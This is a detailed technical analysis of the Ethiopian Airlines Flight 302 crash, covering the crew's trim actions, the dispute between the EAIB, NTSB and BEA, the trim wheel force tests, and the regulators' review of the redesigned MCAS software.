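The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches while the captain was still trimming. The captain agreed at 05:40:36, and the first officer confirmed the cutout a second later. According to the EAIB, the trim input ended at 05:40:37 and the switches moved at about 05:40:38, but the BEA said the switches moved during the nine seconds of trimming.

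That one-second difference affects how to judge the captain. In the BEA's sequence, the first officer may have cut the power while the captain was still pressing the thumb switches, ending the recorded input. In the EAIB's, the captain released the switches first, just after the ground-proximity warning had stopped. The trim channel alone cannot show which happened, because it stops registering thumb-switch inputs at cutout.

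### Two and a half minutes without electric trim

The cutout switches worked as the directive intended. The flight control computer issued a third MCAS command at 05:40:43, but the stabilizer did not move. The thumb switches had lost power too, so the crew were left with only the column and the trim wheel.

The nose rose when both pilots pulled on their control columns but fell when the captain pulled alone, as he had to whenever the first officer answered the radio or reached for something else. The pull averaged 94 pounds over this period, well above the certification rule's short-term limit of 75 pounds.

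At 05:41:47 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try it manually. One of them may have been pressing the thumb switches without realizing that the cutout had disabled them. The directive had not explained this effect of the cutout, and the recorder could not register such an attempt.

The voice recorder then picked up a click like that of the trim wheel handle unfolding. After about four seconds of effort, the first officer said that it was not working. Leeham News' *ET302 crash report, the first analysis*, which was based on the preliminary report, described the crew as trying to trim by hand for two minutes. The fuller transcript in the final report supports only the one attempt of about four seconds.

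The EAIB's analysis in AeroInside puts the mistrim at 2.7 units, which would have taken about 40 turns of the trim wheel to correct. Even if the wheel had turned freely, the first officer would have needed most of a minute, and the captain would have had to hold the column alone during that time. The EAIB gave the airspeed at this point as 340 knots, but its own account of the flight shows that the right-hand airspeed had settled between 360 and 375 knots by then. At 367 knots, near the middle of that range, dynamic pressure is about 17 percent higher than at 340, so the load on the tail may have been greater than the EAIB's figure implies.

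Boeing's training manual suggested that both pilots turn the trim wheel, but the EAIB considered this impractical because the captain needed both hands to hold the nose up. The roller coaster technique would have required losing altitude. The airplane was about 3,000 feet above the airfield, and it would have lost 2,000 feet during forty turns of the wheel at the descent rate of 50 feet per second used in the earlier example. The technique could in theory have worked, but the crew had no instructions for it and had just heard repeated ground-proximity warnings.

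### Why the crew restored the power

The airplane gained height during these minutes, but by 05:43:08 the climb had almost stopped. It was then 6,200 feet above the airfield, and the crew had begun a right turn back toward it. The captain told the first officer that "pitch is not enough" and then said "put them up". The voice recorder picked up a sound like the cutout switches moving back to normal.

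The EAIB acknowledged that this went against the directive and Boeing's bulletin. It also reported that pilots in a simulator tried and failed to land with the same mistrim and the switches at CUTOUT. If the crew could not free the trim wheel, following the directive gave them no demonstrated way to land.

Restoring electric trim power gave the captain back a control he knew could move the stabilizer. Because the MAX's cutout switches had been rewired, it also reconnected MCAS.

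How he then used the thumb switches mattered more than the restored power. MCAS had issued no new command since 05:40:43. Its fourth command came about five seconds after the last of his two short presses, and some ten seconds after the cutout switches went back to normal. The five-second gap fits the reset that the FAA described. The two presses together recovered about 0.2 units of trim, and the fourth command took away 1.3.

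The fourth command was shorter than the first, probably because MCAS applied less trim at higher Mach numbers. As it ended, the pilots' pull on the column fell from 100 to 78 pounds in 3.5 seconds. Fatigue is a likely reason, since they had been pulling for more than three minutes. In the same 3.5 seconds, the nose went from 0.5 degrees above the horizon to 7.8 degrees below it, and the rate of descent passed 5,000 feet per minute.

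Either pilot could have interrupted this command by using the thumb switches or the cutout switches, or by gripping the trim wheel. The recorder shows no further nose-up trim. The captain was shouting for the first officer to pitch up, and both pilots pulled on their columns. The EAIB gives the greatest force in the dive as 110 pounds in one passage and 180 pounds in another. When the recording ended, the nose was more than 40 degrees down.

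### The dispute over the final report

The EAIB's report, published on December 23, 2022, identified repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, which made the airplane dive, as the probable cause of the crash. It attributed the commands to a false angle-of-attack input and what it called an "unrecoverable activation system". The contributing factors it listed included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's untested assumptions about pilots and the lack of training on MCAS, and none concerned the crew's handling of the airplane. The head of the investigation, Amdeye Ayalew, accused Boeing of failing to disclose the problems with MCAS early enough (Africanews, 2022).

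The NTSB (2022) published its comments on the draft four days later because the EAIB had left them out of the final report. According to AeroInside, the EAIB had instead linked to an older version. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but wanted to add "the flight crew's inadequate use of manual electric trim and management of thrust". It also proposed listing the airline's failure to prepare its crews to follow the directive and the bulletin as a contributing factor. The NTSB believed a crew could have recovered by managing the event under existing procedures. The NTSB (2023) released a second set of comments on January 24, objecting to several of the EAIB's findings.

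The BEA joined the criticism on January 3, according to AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023). Its investigators had read out both flight recorders. The BEA concentrated on the minutes before MCAS activated. It faulted the crew for skipping the stall and unreliable airspeed procedures, and the captain for insisting on the autopilot. It also criticized the crew for using too little electric trim and not reducing thrust. The one-line summary on the BEA's web page for the accident, *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, lists inappropriate crew actions before the activation of MCAS.

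The EAIB discussed the captain's attempts to engage the autopilot. Boeing's training manual recommended using automation as much as possible in an abnormal situation. Boeing's bulletin described an angle-of-attack failure that occurs "during manual flight only", and the EAIB thought the captain might have concluded that the autopilot would make the problem disappear. That is speculation about his reasoning, but the bulletin's wording allows it, because it ties the sensor failure to manual flight when a sensor can fail at any time and only MCAS depends on manual flight.

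The BEA also criticized Ethiopian Airlines for distributing the post-Lion Air instructions only through Logipad, an electronic document system that did not let the airline check whether pilots had read or understood them. The first officer called for the cutout switches by name, so at least one pilot knew the central instruction, but he may not have known the advice to trim before using them.

The BEA also complained that the EAIB had removed passages showing the first officer's difficulties from the published cockpit transcript. Several lines of that transcript have a time but no words. AeroInside thought the transcript looked complete, but the BEA was better placed to know because it had taken part in the readout. The missing passages make it hard for outsiders to judge how well the pilots worked together.

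In its draft, the EAIB questioned whether the electric trim had worked properly, which bears directly on the counterfactuals. The NTSB replied that Boeing had examined possible trim failures in 2019 and found none that matched the recorder data. The recorder data support the NTSB's position, since the stabilizer responded to the nine-second input at the normal rate.

The parties also disagreed about why the sensor had failed. The NTSB and the BEA attributed the failure to an impact, most likely with a bird, while the EAIB suspected an electrical production defect. In either case, MCAS received the same false reading, and the crew had the same controls to counter its commands.

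### Trimming for longer before cutout

If the stabilizer was 2.7 units out of trim at 2.3, the correct position was about 5.0. At 0.2 degrees per second, the captain would have had to hold the thumb switches for about 23 seconds to move the stabilizer there from its low point of 0.4. His recorded input lasted nine seconds. MCAS could not have interrupted him while he held the switches, and after he released them the first officer would have had about five seconds to cut power to the stabilizer trim.

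A partial correction would also have helped. Each extra second on the thumb switches would have saved three turns of the trim wheel. Five more seconds would have reduced the mistrim to 1.7 units and the number of turns from 40 to about 25. The captain would then have needed less pull on the column, which would have made the wheel easier to turn.

He had a similar opportunity after the first command but pressed the switches for only two seconds. Returning the stabilizer to 4.6 units, where that command had started, would have taken about 12.5 seconds.

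The crew could therefore physically have brought the airplane close to trim before cutout, and the EAIB's word "unrecoverable" is wrong for this part of the flight. Simulator sessions during the investigation also support the critics. Pilots who tried to duplicate the crew's actions felt it was instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed to lighten the column, though they admitted that pressing the switch for that long was unusual in normal flying. They also knew which failure they were facing, while the captain had to work it out for himself with the stick shaker running.

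The EAIB defended the crew's use of the cutout switches, saying that the checklist and their training called for it. Pilots had learned to stop a runaway immediately with the switches and then trim by hand. The EAIB considered the directive's optional note about trimming first inconsistent with both the numbered steps and the training. In April 2019, Satcom Guru had already argued that pilots needed much more emphasis on getting the aircraft close to trim before using the switches.

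The NTSB's criticism is strongest for the captain's first response. The checklist told him to control pitch with the column and the thumb switches, but he pressed the switches for only two seconds, which left nearly all of the heavy force on the column. The criticism is weaker for his second response, when he trimmed for much longer than usual and the crew then used the cutout switches as instructed.

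### Reducing the thrust

The case that the crew departed from procedure is clearer for thrust. The memorized stall procedure required them to disconnect the autothrottle when the stick shaker activated. According to the BEA, the checklist for unreliable airspeed called for 10 degrees of pitch and 80 percent fan speed with the flaps extended, but the engines stayed at about 94 percent. In 2019, AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* had already noted this unusually high setting.

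The crew selected a speed of 238 knots just before retracting the flaps. In the 38 seconds between the first MCAS command and cutout, the airplane accelerated from 267 to 332 knots. Dynamic pressure is almost twice as high at 332 knots as at 238, and 2.4 times as high at 367. The BEA concluded that the excessive speed, combined with insufficient trim, made the forces on both the column and the trim wheel unmanageable.

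The EAIB attributed the force on the wheel to the captain's pull on the column, not to airspeed. It cited Boeing's manual, which allows pilots either to accelerate or to decelerate while trimming, and the investigators' trials, in which the wheel was extremely hard to turn at both 220 and 340 knots.

Neither reason shows that speed was irrelevant. Boeing advised changing speed toward the in-trim speed, which would make no sense if speed had no effect. A trim wheel that is too hard to turn at 220 knots can also be even harder to turn at 340. The trials do support the narrower conclusion that slowing down might not have been enough to free the wheel while the captain was still pulling hard on the control column.

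Slowing down also had disadvantages. With the stabilizer stuck nose-down, the mistrim would have grown in degrees even as the air loads fell. Reducing thrust would also have let the nose drop at first, because thrust from engines mounted below the wing helps hold it up. It would have helped most before the first MCAS command or soon after it, when the airplane was still near a normal climb speed. Lower thrust would have slowed the growth of the forces and given the pilots more time, but they would still have needed trim to correct the stabilizer.

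The captain had reasons not to notice that he needed to slow down. The stick shaker and the red and black band warned him that he was flying too slowly, even as his displayed speed kept rising. The false minimum speed had risen above the maximum operating speed of 340 knots, so no speed was within the displayed limits. Leeham News also noted that pilots keep thrust high and climb slowly when the stick shaker is active and their airspeed readings disagree.

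Those reasons account better for the first two minutes than for the rest of the flight. The overspeed warning began at 05:41:21, and within ten seconds both pilots had said "speed". The first officer's display showed the correct airspeed. After that, workload is a more convincing explanation than confusion over the displays. The captain was pulling against a load of about 100 pounds and repeatedly asking for help, and the first officer had few total flight hours. The BEA believed the physical effort had probably reduced the crew's awareness of the situation and their capacity to think.

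### Holding the thumb switches after power returned

The crew's last good opportunity to retrim the airplane came in the ten seconds between the return of power and the fourth MCAS command. If the captain had held the thumb switches from 05:43:11, the stabilizer would have moved from 2.1 to about 4.1 units by 05:43:21, and MCAS would not have started its command at that moment. If column force is roughly proportional to mistrim, the pull would have fallen from about 94 pounds to 30. About five more seconds of trimming would have brought the airplane into trim, and the crew could then have cut the power again before MCAS restarted.

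This estimate assumes the normal trim rate. The captain's two presses lasted about two seconds in all and recovered 0.2 units, which is half the normal rate. His two-second press at 05:40:14 also trimmed at half the normal rate, so the cause may be the rounding of short times or a slow start each time the motor runs. Even at that rate, ten seconds of trimming would have recovered a full unit. The airplane was still more than 6,000 feet above the airfield, so recovery was physically plausible until the fourth command began.

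The hardest part of the flight to explain is why the captain stopped trimming so soon. Leeham News called it a mystery, since he had moved the stabilizer with a long press less than three minutes earlier. The transcript shows that he was also dealing with the autopilot. He had just asked for it again, and its disconnect warning sounded as he began to trim. He then told the first officer to leave it, said "it's ok", and turned his attention to climbing and to the heading back to the airport. He may have felt the force on the column ease somewhat and thought the trim was working.

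A pilot who remembered the warning in Boeing's bulletin about the five-second restart would have had a strong reason to keep pressing the trim switches. But the directive omitted that warning and gave no instructions for trimming after restoring power. After minutes of pulling hard on the control column, the captain had to improvise while the stick shaker and the overspeed warning were both active.

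The NTSB and the BEA were right that MCAS did not make the crash inevitable, but that does not show that most crews would have trimmed for long enough. Of the four pilots who flew against false MCAS commands on the two Lion Air flights and Flight 302, at least two pressed the trim switches for a few seconds at a time, which left most of the mistrim in place. Four pilots are too few to give a reliable rate, but Boeing had assumed in its safety case that crews would trim all the way back to neutral.

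## Tests of the trim wheel, 2019 to 2020

On Flight 302, the first officer tried the trim wheel for about four seconds and told the captain that it was not working. Nobody can tell from the voice recording how hard he pushed or how much force he needed to turn the wheel. Ethiopian investigators investigated the force needed in 2019, first in a training simulator and then on a Boeing test rig. Regulators studied a different case, the largest mistrim that the redesigned MAX could still reach, and concluded that pilots could turn the wheel.

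### The Ethiopian simulator trials

The Ethiopian investigators held three sessions in a MAX full-flight simulator in Addis Ababa between July 19 and July 31, 2019. They set the simulator, which CAE built for airline training, to match the weight, balance and weather of Flight 302. They published the results in the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2020). The EAIB final report also covers these sessions.

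In the first session, the pilots set the thrust and trim to where they were when the Flight 302 crew used the cutout switches, then tried to climb to 14,000 feet. Both pilots pulled on their columns and raised the nose to 5 to 10 degrees above the horizon. They described the force as unbearable for as long as they had to hold it.

The second session tested the wheel at 10,000 feet. The pilots first found the stabilizer setting that kept the airplane level with no force on the column. It was 6.8 units at 220 knots, 6.2 at 250 and 5.3 at 300. They then moved the stabilizer too far nose-down and cut power to the trim motor. One pilot held the airplane level while the other tried to crank the wheel through two turns. Each pilot tried the wheel, and if one could not move it, both tried together. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau does not say who held the column while both were cranking.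 The third session repeated the test with the same result.

| Airspeed | Stabilizer setting | Mistrim | Relative load | What the pilots found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 knots | 4.5 units | 2.3 units | 2.3 | Some difficulty; completed two turns |
| 220 knots | 3.5 units | 3.3 units | 3.3 | Great difficulty; did not complete two turns |
| 220 knots | 2.5 units | 4.3 units | 4.3 | Barely movable; did not complete one turn |
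| 250 knots | 2.5 units | 3.7 units | 4.8 | Not movable |
| 300 knots | 2.5 units | 2.8 units | 5.2 | Not movable |

The relative load is a rough estimate that multiplies the mistrim by the dynamic pressure, with the pressure at 220 knots set to 1. At 300 knots with 2.8 units of mistrim, it is 2.8 × (300/220)², or 5.2. The pilots' ratings get worse as the relative load rises, but they do not follow the mistrim alone. The pilots could barely move the wheel at 220 knots with 4.3 units of mistrim, and could not move it at 300 knots with 2.8. There are only five ratings, and the pattern may partly reflect how CAE programmed the wheel. The investigators' figures for Flight 302, 340 knots and 2.5 units of mistrim, give a relative load of about 6.0.

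In the investigators' trials, pilots could not move the trim wheel with a mistrim of 3.7 units at 250 knots or 2.8 units at 300 knots. Aviation Week reported that the wheel was "not movable" above 220 knots with a mistrim of 2.5 degrees or more, but the 2.5 in the investigators' table is the stabilizer's setting, not the mistrim. The investigators did not try the milder settings of 3.5 and 4.5 units at 250 or 300 knots, so the trials give no result for mistrims between 0.8 and 2.7 units at those speeds.

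The trials also show roughly how much the Flight 302 crew could have gained by slowing down. The stabilizer was at about 2.3 units when the first officer tried the wheel, close to the 2.5 in the simulator. At that setting, slowing from 300 to 220 knots increased the mistrim from 2.8 to 4.3 units, because a slower airplane needs more nose-up trim. The relative load still fell by about a sixth, and the wheel went from not movable to barely movable, but the pilots could not complete a single turn while the airplane stayed level. The number of turns needed to get back in trim rose from 42 to about 65.

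### Forces on Boeing's test rig

The simulator trials produced ratings but no force measurements in pounds. In December 2019, a team from the EAIB, the NTSB, the BEA, the FAA and Boeing used Boeing's Flight Controls Test Rig in Seattle to measure the trim wheel force. The team also used Boeing's engineering simulator that week, but did not try the trim wheel there because it was not calibrated for the MAX.

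| Condition on the rig | Expected force | Measured force | What the participants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground, not moving | 10 pounds | 9.3 pounds | Easy |
| 12,000 feet, 250 knots, in trim | 15 pounds | 15 pounds | A little harder; one hand was enough |
| 12,000 feet, 340 knots, in trim | 21 pounds | 21 pounds | Jerky and straining; 15 turns would be tiring |
| 15,000 feet, 340 knots, 1.5 units of mistrim | 35 pounds | 30 to 40 pounds | Impossible with one hand; possible but awkward with two |

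In fast flight, the trim wheel takes some effort to turn even when the airplane is in trim. On the ground, a force of 9.3 pounds overcame the drag in the mechanism. Air loads added about 6 pounds at 250 knots and about 12 at 340, roughly in proportion to the square of the speed. At 340 knots, the effort affected the participants' speech. A mistrim of 1.5 units then added another 9 to 19 pounds, and the difficulty surprised some of the participants.

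The rig could not reproduce more than 1.5 units of mistrim, so the team could not measure the force for Flight 302. Boeing instead calculated a force of 42 to 53 pounds for 2.5 degrees of mistrim at 340 knots, according to Aviation Week. The rig results are consistent with this: if the force rises linearly from 21 pounds in trim to between 30 and 40 pounds at 1.5 units, it reaches between 36 and 53 pounds at 2.5. The actual force may have been higher, because the airplane was probably flying faster than 340 knots.

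The investigators thought the fourth test confirmed the first officer's remark, and took "not working" to mean "hard to move". That is a fair reading if he used one hand. It is still unknown whether he could have turned the wheel with two hands, because nobody could test 2.5 units on the rig. He would also have needed to turn it about 40 times. The participants thought 15 turns at 21 pounds would be tiring, and his first turns would have taken at least twice that force.

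### A US crew tries the roller coaster

A US-based MAX crew had the same problem in a simulator before either Ethiopian test. The pilots flew the session voluntarily during routine recurrent training to practice recovering from a severe nose-down runaway like the one on Flight 302, according to ATW's *US pilots stunned by Ethiopian MAX crash simulator scenario*.

The simulator crew had a much easier start than the Ethiopian crew. They began at 10,000 feet and a moderate 250 knots, and knew in advance that MCAS would misfire, as Greenspun (2019) pointed out in *Boeing 737 MAX runaway trim scenario in a sim*. Even so, the captain had to pull hard to keep the airplane level, and the first officer could not move the trim wheel a full turn.

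The crew recovered with the roller coaster technique, cranking the trim wheel while the nose dropped, and had to repeat the sequence several times. Aviation Week reported that high descent rates early in the recovery took the airplane as low as 2,000 feet, so the technique used up to 8,000 feet of altitude.

AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews* suggested that the maneuver might have helped both accident crews if they had known about it. It would have been little use on Lion Air 610, whose crew never cut power to the electric trim and could still use it. On Flight 302, the first officer tried the wheel about 3,000 feet above the airfield, far less height than the US crew lost. Crews who practiced the technique might lose less. One of the US pilots told Aviation Week that he did not think the situation would be survivable at 350 knots below 5,000 feet.

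This was a single session, and AVweb describes the device only as a 737 simulator. The result is good evidence that the technique can free a wheel that a pilot otherwise cannot turn. It is weaker evidence for the exact height a crew would need, because the height used in the session depends on how accurately the simulator reproduced the wheel forces.

### Simulators with the wrong wheel forces

The rig tests gave reason to doubt the simulators' accuracy at high speed. The participants compared the rig with the CAE training simulator by feel and found the two close on the ground and at 250 knots in trim, but at 340 knots the rig's wheel was harder to turn. The investigators reported no such comparison for the mistrimmed case, which matters most.

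If the training simulator's trim wheel was also too easy to turn when the airplane was out of trim, the July 2019 ratings understate the difficulty in a real airplane. Pilots who had practiced on that simulator would also have expected the wheel to turn more easily at high speed than it did in a real airplane.

According to FlightGlobal, the FAA and EASA directives that returned the MAX to service required simulator operators to update their devices to match the modified airplane and to check that the manual trim produced the proper forces. If the forces were not adequate for the training objectives, EASA required the operator to declare the simulator unsuitable for trim wheel training. The FAA likewise told operators that they "must not allow" such training on those simulators.

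These rules kept pilots from learning the wrong force on an inaccurate simulator, but they did not guarantee that every airline had an accurate one nearby. They also left the simulator's operator to judge first whether the force was adequate. The passages that FlightGlobal quotes define an adequate force by the aims of the training and give no figure in pounds.

### What regulators asked Boeing to show

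European regulators raised concerns about the manual trim wheel early in their review. IndustryWeek reported that EASA's list of demands included the difficulty pilots might have turning the wheel, and that a person familiar with the FAA's work said the FAA had similar questions. EASA's executive director, Patrick Ky, gave a presentation to the European Parliament on September 3, 2019. A participant in the PPRuNe thread *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures* quoted one item from it: "Too high forces needed to move the manual trim wheel".

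The participant saw no easy fix and thought that software could, at best, make a runaway extremely unlikely. Regulators took a similar approach, requiring software that limits how far a failure can mistrim the airplane rather than a new wheel or different gearing. They then asked whether pilots could turn the existing wheel within that limit.

Whether a pilot can turn the trim wheel by hand depends on how much force the wheel requires and how much the pilot can supply. The certification rules gave no figure for the pilot's force. Rule 25.143 sets maximum forces for the control column and rudder pedals, but not for the trim wheel. Because guidance on wheel forces was lacking, EASA handled the question in certification review item B-17, the European counterpart of an FAA issue paper.

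FlightGlobal reports that Boeing adopted a method EASA proposed for comparing the wheel forces with pilots' strength. Under this method, "a single pilot at the lower end of the human capability" must be able to move the wheel with one or two hands in every out-of-trim condition that could follow a failure, unless Boeing had shown the failure to be extremely improbable. In certification, that term describes failures that engineers do not expect during the whole service life of an airplane type.

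This was a stricter test than one based on an average pilot, and it did not assume that the other pilot would help with the cranking. But it allowed the pilot to crank with both hands, which leaves the other pilot to hold the nose up alone. The method therefore makes sense only if the mistrim is small enough for one person to hold on the column.

### How strong pilots are

The FAA already had evidence that its force limits were too high for many people. Beringer (2019), in *NextGen Final Report*, described strength tests that the agency's medical institute ran on pilots and nonpilots at three sites in Oklahoma and Texas. The researchers aimed to recruit 300 participants, with men and women spread across five age groups. Each person pushed or pulled a control as hard as possible, and the researchers recorded the force at three seconds.

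More than 60 percent of the women exerted less than the rule's short-term force on every type of control. Between 15 and 65 percent of the men did, depending on the control. Beringer could not establish where the official limits came from, but several sources suggested they came from tests on young male Air Force recruits in the 1950s. He recommended revising the limits.

The study covered control yokes, sticks, rudder pedals and helicopter collective levers, but not trim wheels. Cranking a wheel beside the seat is a different movement from pulling a yoke, so the results cannot show how many pilots could turn a trim wheel against 40 pounds of force. They are more relevant to the pilot holding the control column. In a smaller group of 42 female pilots, only 60 to 70 percent could hold the reference pitch force on a yoke for four minutes or more.

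For the MAX, the FAA relied on separate strength tests. In the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the final rule that allowed the MAX to return to service, the agency described three pieces of work on the wheel:

1. An analysis gave the force at the wheel for different combinations of dynamic pressure and mistrim.
2. Strength tests measured what men and women of a representative range of body sizes could do.
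3. FAA flight tests checked the calculated forces and assessed whether pilots could control the airplane through to a safe landing.

According to the FAA, the flight tests and analysis included mistrims well beyond any that a failure of the new MCAS could cause. They also covered the most critical airplane configurations, at speeds up to the maximum operating limit. The agency concluded that turning the wheel did not require exceptional skill or strength, or any special handling technique.

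The flight tests filled a gap left by the Ethiopian work, because tests on a simulator or rig cannot fully confirm its force model. The flight tests were probably not extensive, since the FAA reported about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator testing for the whole MAX review, and manual trim was only one subject. The FAA also analyzed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests.

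EASA reached the same conclusion on somewhat different grounds. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes the maximum required wheel forces as acceptable, given the monitoring in the new software. EASA said this also depended on updated emergency procedures and new training, which included practical exercises with stabilizer trim and runaway trim.

EASA's own pilots tested all the relevant failures in a simulator or in flight, except one that the agency called a "trim re-sync failure". The pandemic had limited their access to Boeing's engineering simulator, so EASA relied partly on tests by other authorities and planned to complete its own after the MAX returned to service.

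### The objections of 2020

The FAA had published its proposed rule in August 2020 and received about 230 submissions. Several organizations objected to the manual trim system over the force a crew would need to control and trim the airplane after MCAS or Speed Trim failed. The objectors included three pilot unions (the Allied Pilots Association, the Air Line Pilots Association and the British Airline Pilots Association), Ethiopian Airlines and the aviation authority of the United Arab Emirates.

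Some commenters asked whether the wheel gave pilots enough mechanical advantage and whether anyone had evaluated it in flight. One doubted that every pilot was strong enough to make the number of turns required, and proposed a yearly strength test in which pilots would pull a column or turn a trim wheel under simulated emergency conditions.

The FAA replied that the high forces on Flight 302 resulted from a large mistrim combined with excessive airspeed. It said the new software would limit the mistrim after any foreseeable failure, so a pilot could control pitch with the column alone. Pilots would need the wheel only in unlikely cases, and the agency cited its analysis, strength tests and flight tests as evidence that they could then turn it. It did not change the manual trim system or its procedures in response to the comments.

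In its reply, the FAA directly answered the question about flight tests and gave a good reason to reject the yearly strength test. If a pilot at the lower end of the strength range can turn the wheel, screening pilots for strength adds little. Its answer about the number of turns was less complete, because it did not say whether its strength tests measured repeated effort. A person who can start the wheel moving may not be able to keep it moving for 20 or 30 turns.

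Its explanation of Flight 302 also attributed more to airspeed than the simulator trials support, since the wheel was barely movable even at 220 knots with the stabilizer at 2.5 units. The FAA's case therefore depends on the limit on mistrim.

The conclusion about the wheel also affected the FAA's decision on the cutout switches. Many commenters wanted the NG's separate switches back. The FAA answered that pilots would not need the cutout switches after the failures that the new MCAS detects, and that if they did use them, they could trim by hand with forces the agency had found acceptable.

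The FAA's statement that pilots need no special technique seems slightly at odds with the revised training, which teaches techniques for using manual trim effectively, but the two are compatible if those techniques are ordinary. FlightGlobal mentions one from the new procedures, slowing down to reduce the air load on the stabilizer and the effort needed to turn the wheel. The roller coaster maneuver would be a special technique, and the FAA's conclusion implies that pilots should not need it to turn the wheel after the redesign.

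### Where the approved range ends

The Ethiopian and FAA results are compatible because they concern different mistrims. In Addis Ababa, the wheel could not be moved at 2.8 units and 300 knots. The regulators approved the wheel for the smaller mistrims that a failure could still cause under the new software. The rig's fourth test, at 1.5 units and 340 knots, may lie near the boundary.

That test would probably meet EASA's standard for a pilot who can push with 40 pounds using two hands, but it would be uncomfortable for both pilots. Getting back in trim would take about 22 turns. If the pull on the column is proportional to the mistrim, the figures from Flight 302 suggest that the other pilot would start with a load of around 50 pounds, which is within rule 25.143's limit for a short pull with two hands but above its long-term limit of 10 pounds. Both pilots' loads would fall as the stabilizer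 moved.

An outsider cannot check whether a MAX crew could still face that case, because the FAA and EASA explained their conclusions without giving the numbers behind them. They left out:

- the largest mistrim a failure can cause under the new software, at each airspeed
- the calculated and measured wheel forces, and the mistrims flown in the FAA's flight tests
- the number of people in the strength tests, their results, and whether they turned a wheel repeatedly
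- the force in pounds that EASA assigned to a pilot at the lower end of human capability

The first of these matters most. If the largest remaining mistrim at 340 knots is well below 1.5 units, the force on the wheel would be closer to the 21 pounds measured in trim, which participants on the rig could manage with some strain. If it is close to 1.5, a crew that uses the cutout switches at high speed may still need one pilot to turn the wheel with both hands while the other holds the column alone.

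## The redesign and what it left unchanged, 2019 to 2021

Boeing added software to the flight control computers that was supposed to keep a failure from leaving the stabilizer badly out of trim, and regulators accepted the hand-cranked trim wheel for that reason. Boeing kept the bypass that lets MCAS trim against the pilot's pull on the control column, and the cutout switches that disable all electric trim at once.

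The FAA explained the strategy in a dispute with Boeing over the word "timeliness". The agency had written that safe flight should not depend on how quickly a crew carried out an emergency procedure. Boeing asked for clarification, saying that any abnormal event calls for a reasonably prompt response. The FAA kept its wording. With the original MCAS, it said, pilots had to use secondary controls "in a particular way" and within a fairly short time. They had to hold the thumb switches for one long input instead of several short ones, use the cutout switches, or grip the trim wheel. After the redesign, a pilot should be able to keep control with the column alone.

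### How the new software limits MCAS

MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors. Once the flaps are up, each flight control computer compares the two readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers switch off MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. According to the FAA, Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage.

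The alert that tells pilots the sensors disagree still has a threshold of 10 degrees, higher than the one for disabling MCAS. A difference of 7 degrees would disable MCAS without triggering the alert, though a light would show that Speed Trim had failed. Some commenters feared that two thresholds would confuse crews. The FAA answered that the alert also has to work at low speed, where the readings naturally differ more than in the flaps-up flight where MCAS operates.

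When the readings agree to within 5.5 degrees, the computer uses the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. Suppose the left sensor reads a steady 4 degrees, the previous result was 4, and a faulty right sensor swings between 2 and 9. The middle value is 4 each time, so the swings have no effect. A small steady error can still influence MCAS, but the FAA tested offsets of up to 5.5 degrees and found the design safe.

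MCAS can start only when the angle of attack rises through a threshold with the flaps up and the autopilot off. It cannot start again until the angle has fallen well below that threshold. All its nose-down trim during one such event counts toward a single allowance of at most 2.5 degrees. The thumb switches still interrupt MCAS but no longer reset it. If the angle is still high and rising when the pilot releases the switches, MCAS can apply only the trim left in the allowance.

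The new logic removes the problem in the earlier worked example, where a pilot who trimmed for only three seconds after each command ended every cycle with the stabilizer further nose-down. The first command would still move the stabilizer from 7 to 4.5 units, and the pilot's input would bring it back to 5.1, but no second command would follow while the false reading persisted.

After a real high-angle-of-attack maneuver, MCAS returns the stabilizer to its starting position. If the pilot has trimmed in the meantime, MCAS removes only the nose-down trim it has added since the pilot's last input.

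Separate MCAS activations could still add up, so Boeing also set a limit on the total. The computer compares the stabilizer's position with the one it had when MCAS first activated. If the gap becomes too large, MCAS and Speed Trim stay off for the rest of the flight. The starting position resets after one continuous minute on autopilot or five continuous minutes of manual flight below the threshold. The FAA says the limit leaves enough elevator for a pilot to hold level flight without touching the trim, and it does not expect MCAS to reach the limit.

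The FAA did not publish the limit in degrees. Commenters asked for the MCAS safety assessment and its fault trees, but the agency refused to release them, saying the law protects Boeing's proprietary data. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much elevator a pilot would have left.

### A monitor between the two computers

Limits on MCAS are little help if the computer that applies them is faulty. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), an independent panel's review of the redesign, reports that certification tests in Boeing's engineering simulator included two very unlikely hardware faults, in a flight control computer's processor and memory. Both moved the stabilizer nose-down, and the FAA office overseeing Boeing judged the result unacceptable. Boeing then reclassified the faults as catastrophic.

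Its solution was to have the computers check each other. Each calculates the correct trim command from the same data as the computer in control and compares the result with the commands sent. When the disagreement adds up to one second, the computer that detected it takes over Speed Trim and MCAS and blocks the other's trim commands. At the MCAS rate, the stabilizer would move about 0.27 degrees in that second. This check does not operate while both computers are flying the airplane together on autopilot, or during automatic landings and go-arounds on airplanes equipped to continue them after a failure.

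The monitor covers false commands from Speed Trim and the autopilot as well as from MCAS. Unlike the cutout switches, it works without any action by the crew.

### The Flight 610 fault under the new logic

On Lion Air 610, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. With the redesigned software, the same fault would develop as follows:

1. On the ground, the computers do not compare the sensors, because wind can move the vanes. A miscalibrated sensor could still reach takeoff if maintenance staff missed it, although the FAA required a test of both sensors on every MAX before its return and a new final check after sensor repairs.
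2. At liftoff, the stick shaker starts and the airspeed and altitude warnings appear, as they did in 2018. The angle-of-attack alert, now active on every MAX, follows after about ten seconds.
3. When the flaps retract, the computers begin comparing the sensors. The difference is far above 5.5 degrees, so they disable MCAS and Speed Trim after the set time.
4. A caution light and the Speed Trim failure light come on. The checklist for that failure tells the crew to continue normal operation.

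The new activation rule would probably protect the crew during the short wait in step 3. A sensor reading 21 degrees too high would most likely have been above the threshold before the flaps came up, so MCAS would not detect the rise that triggers it.

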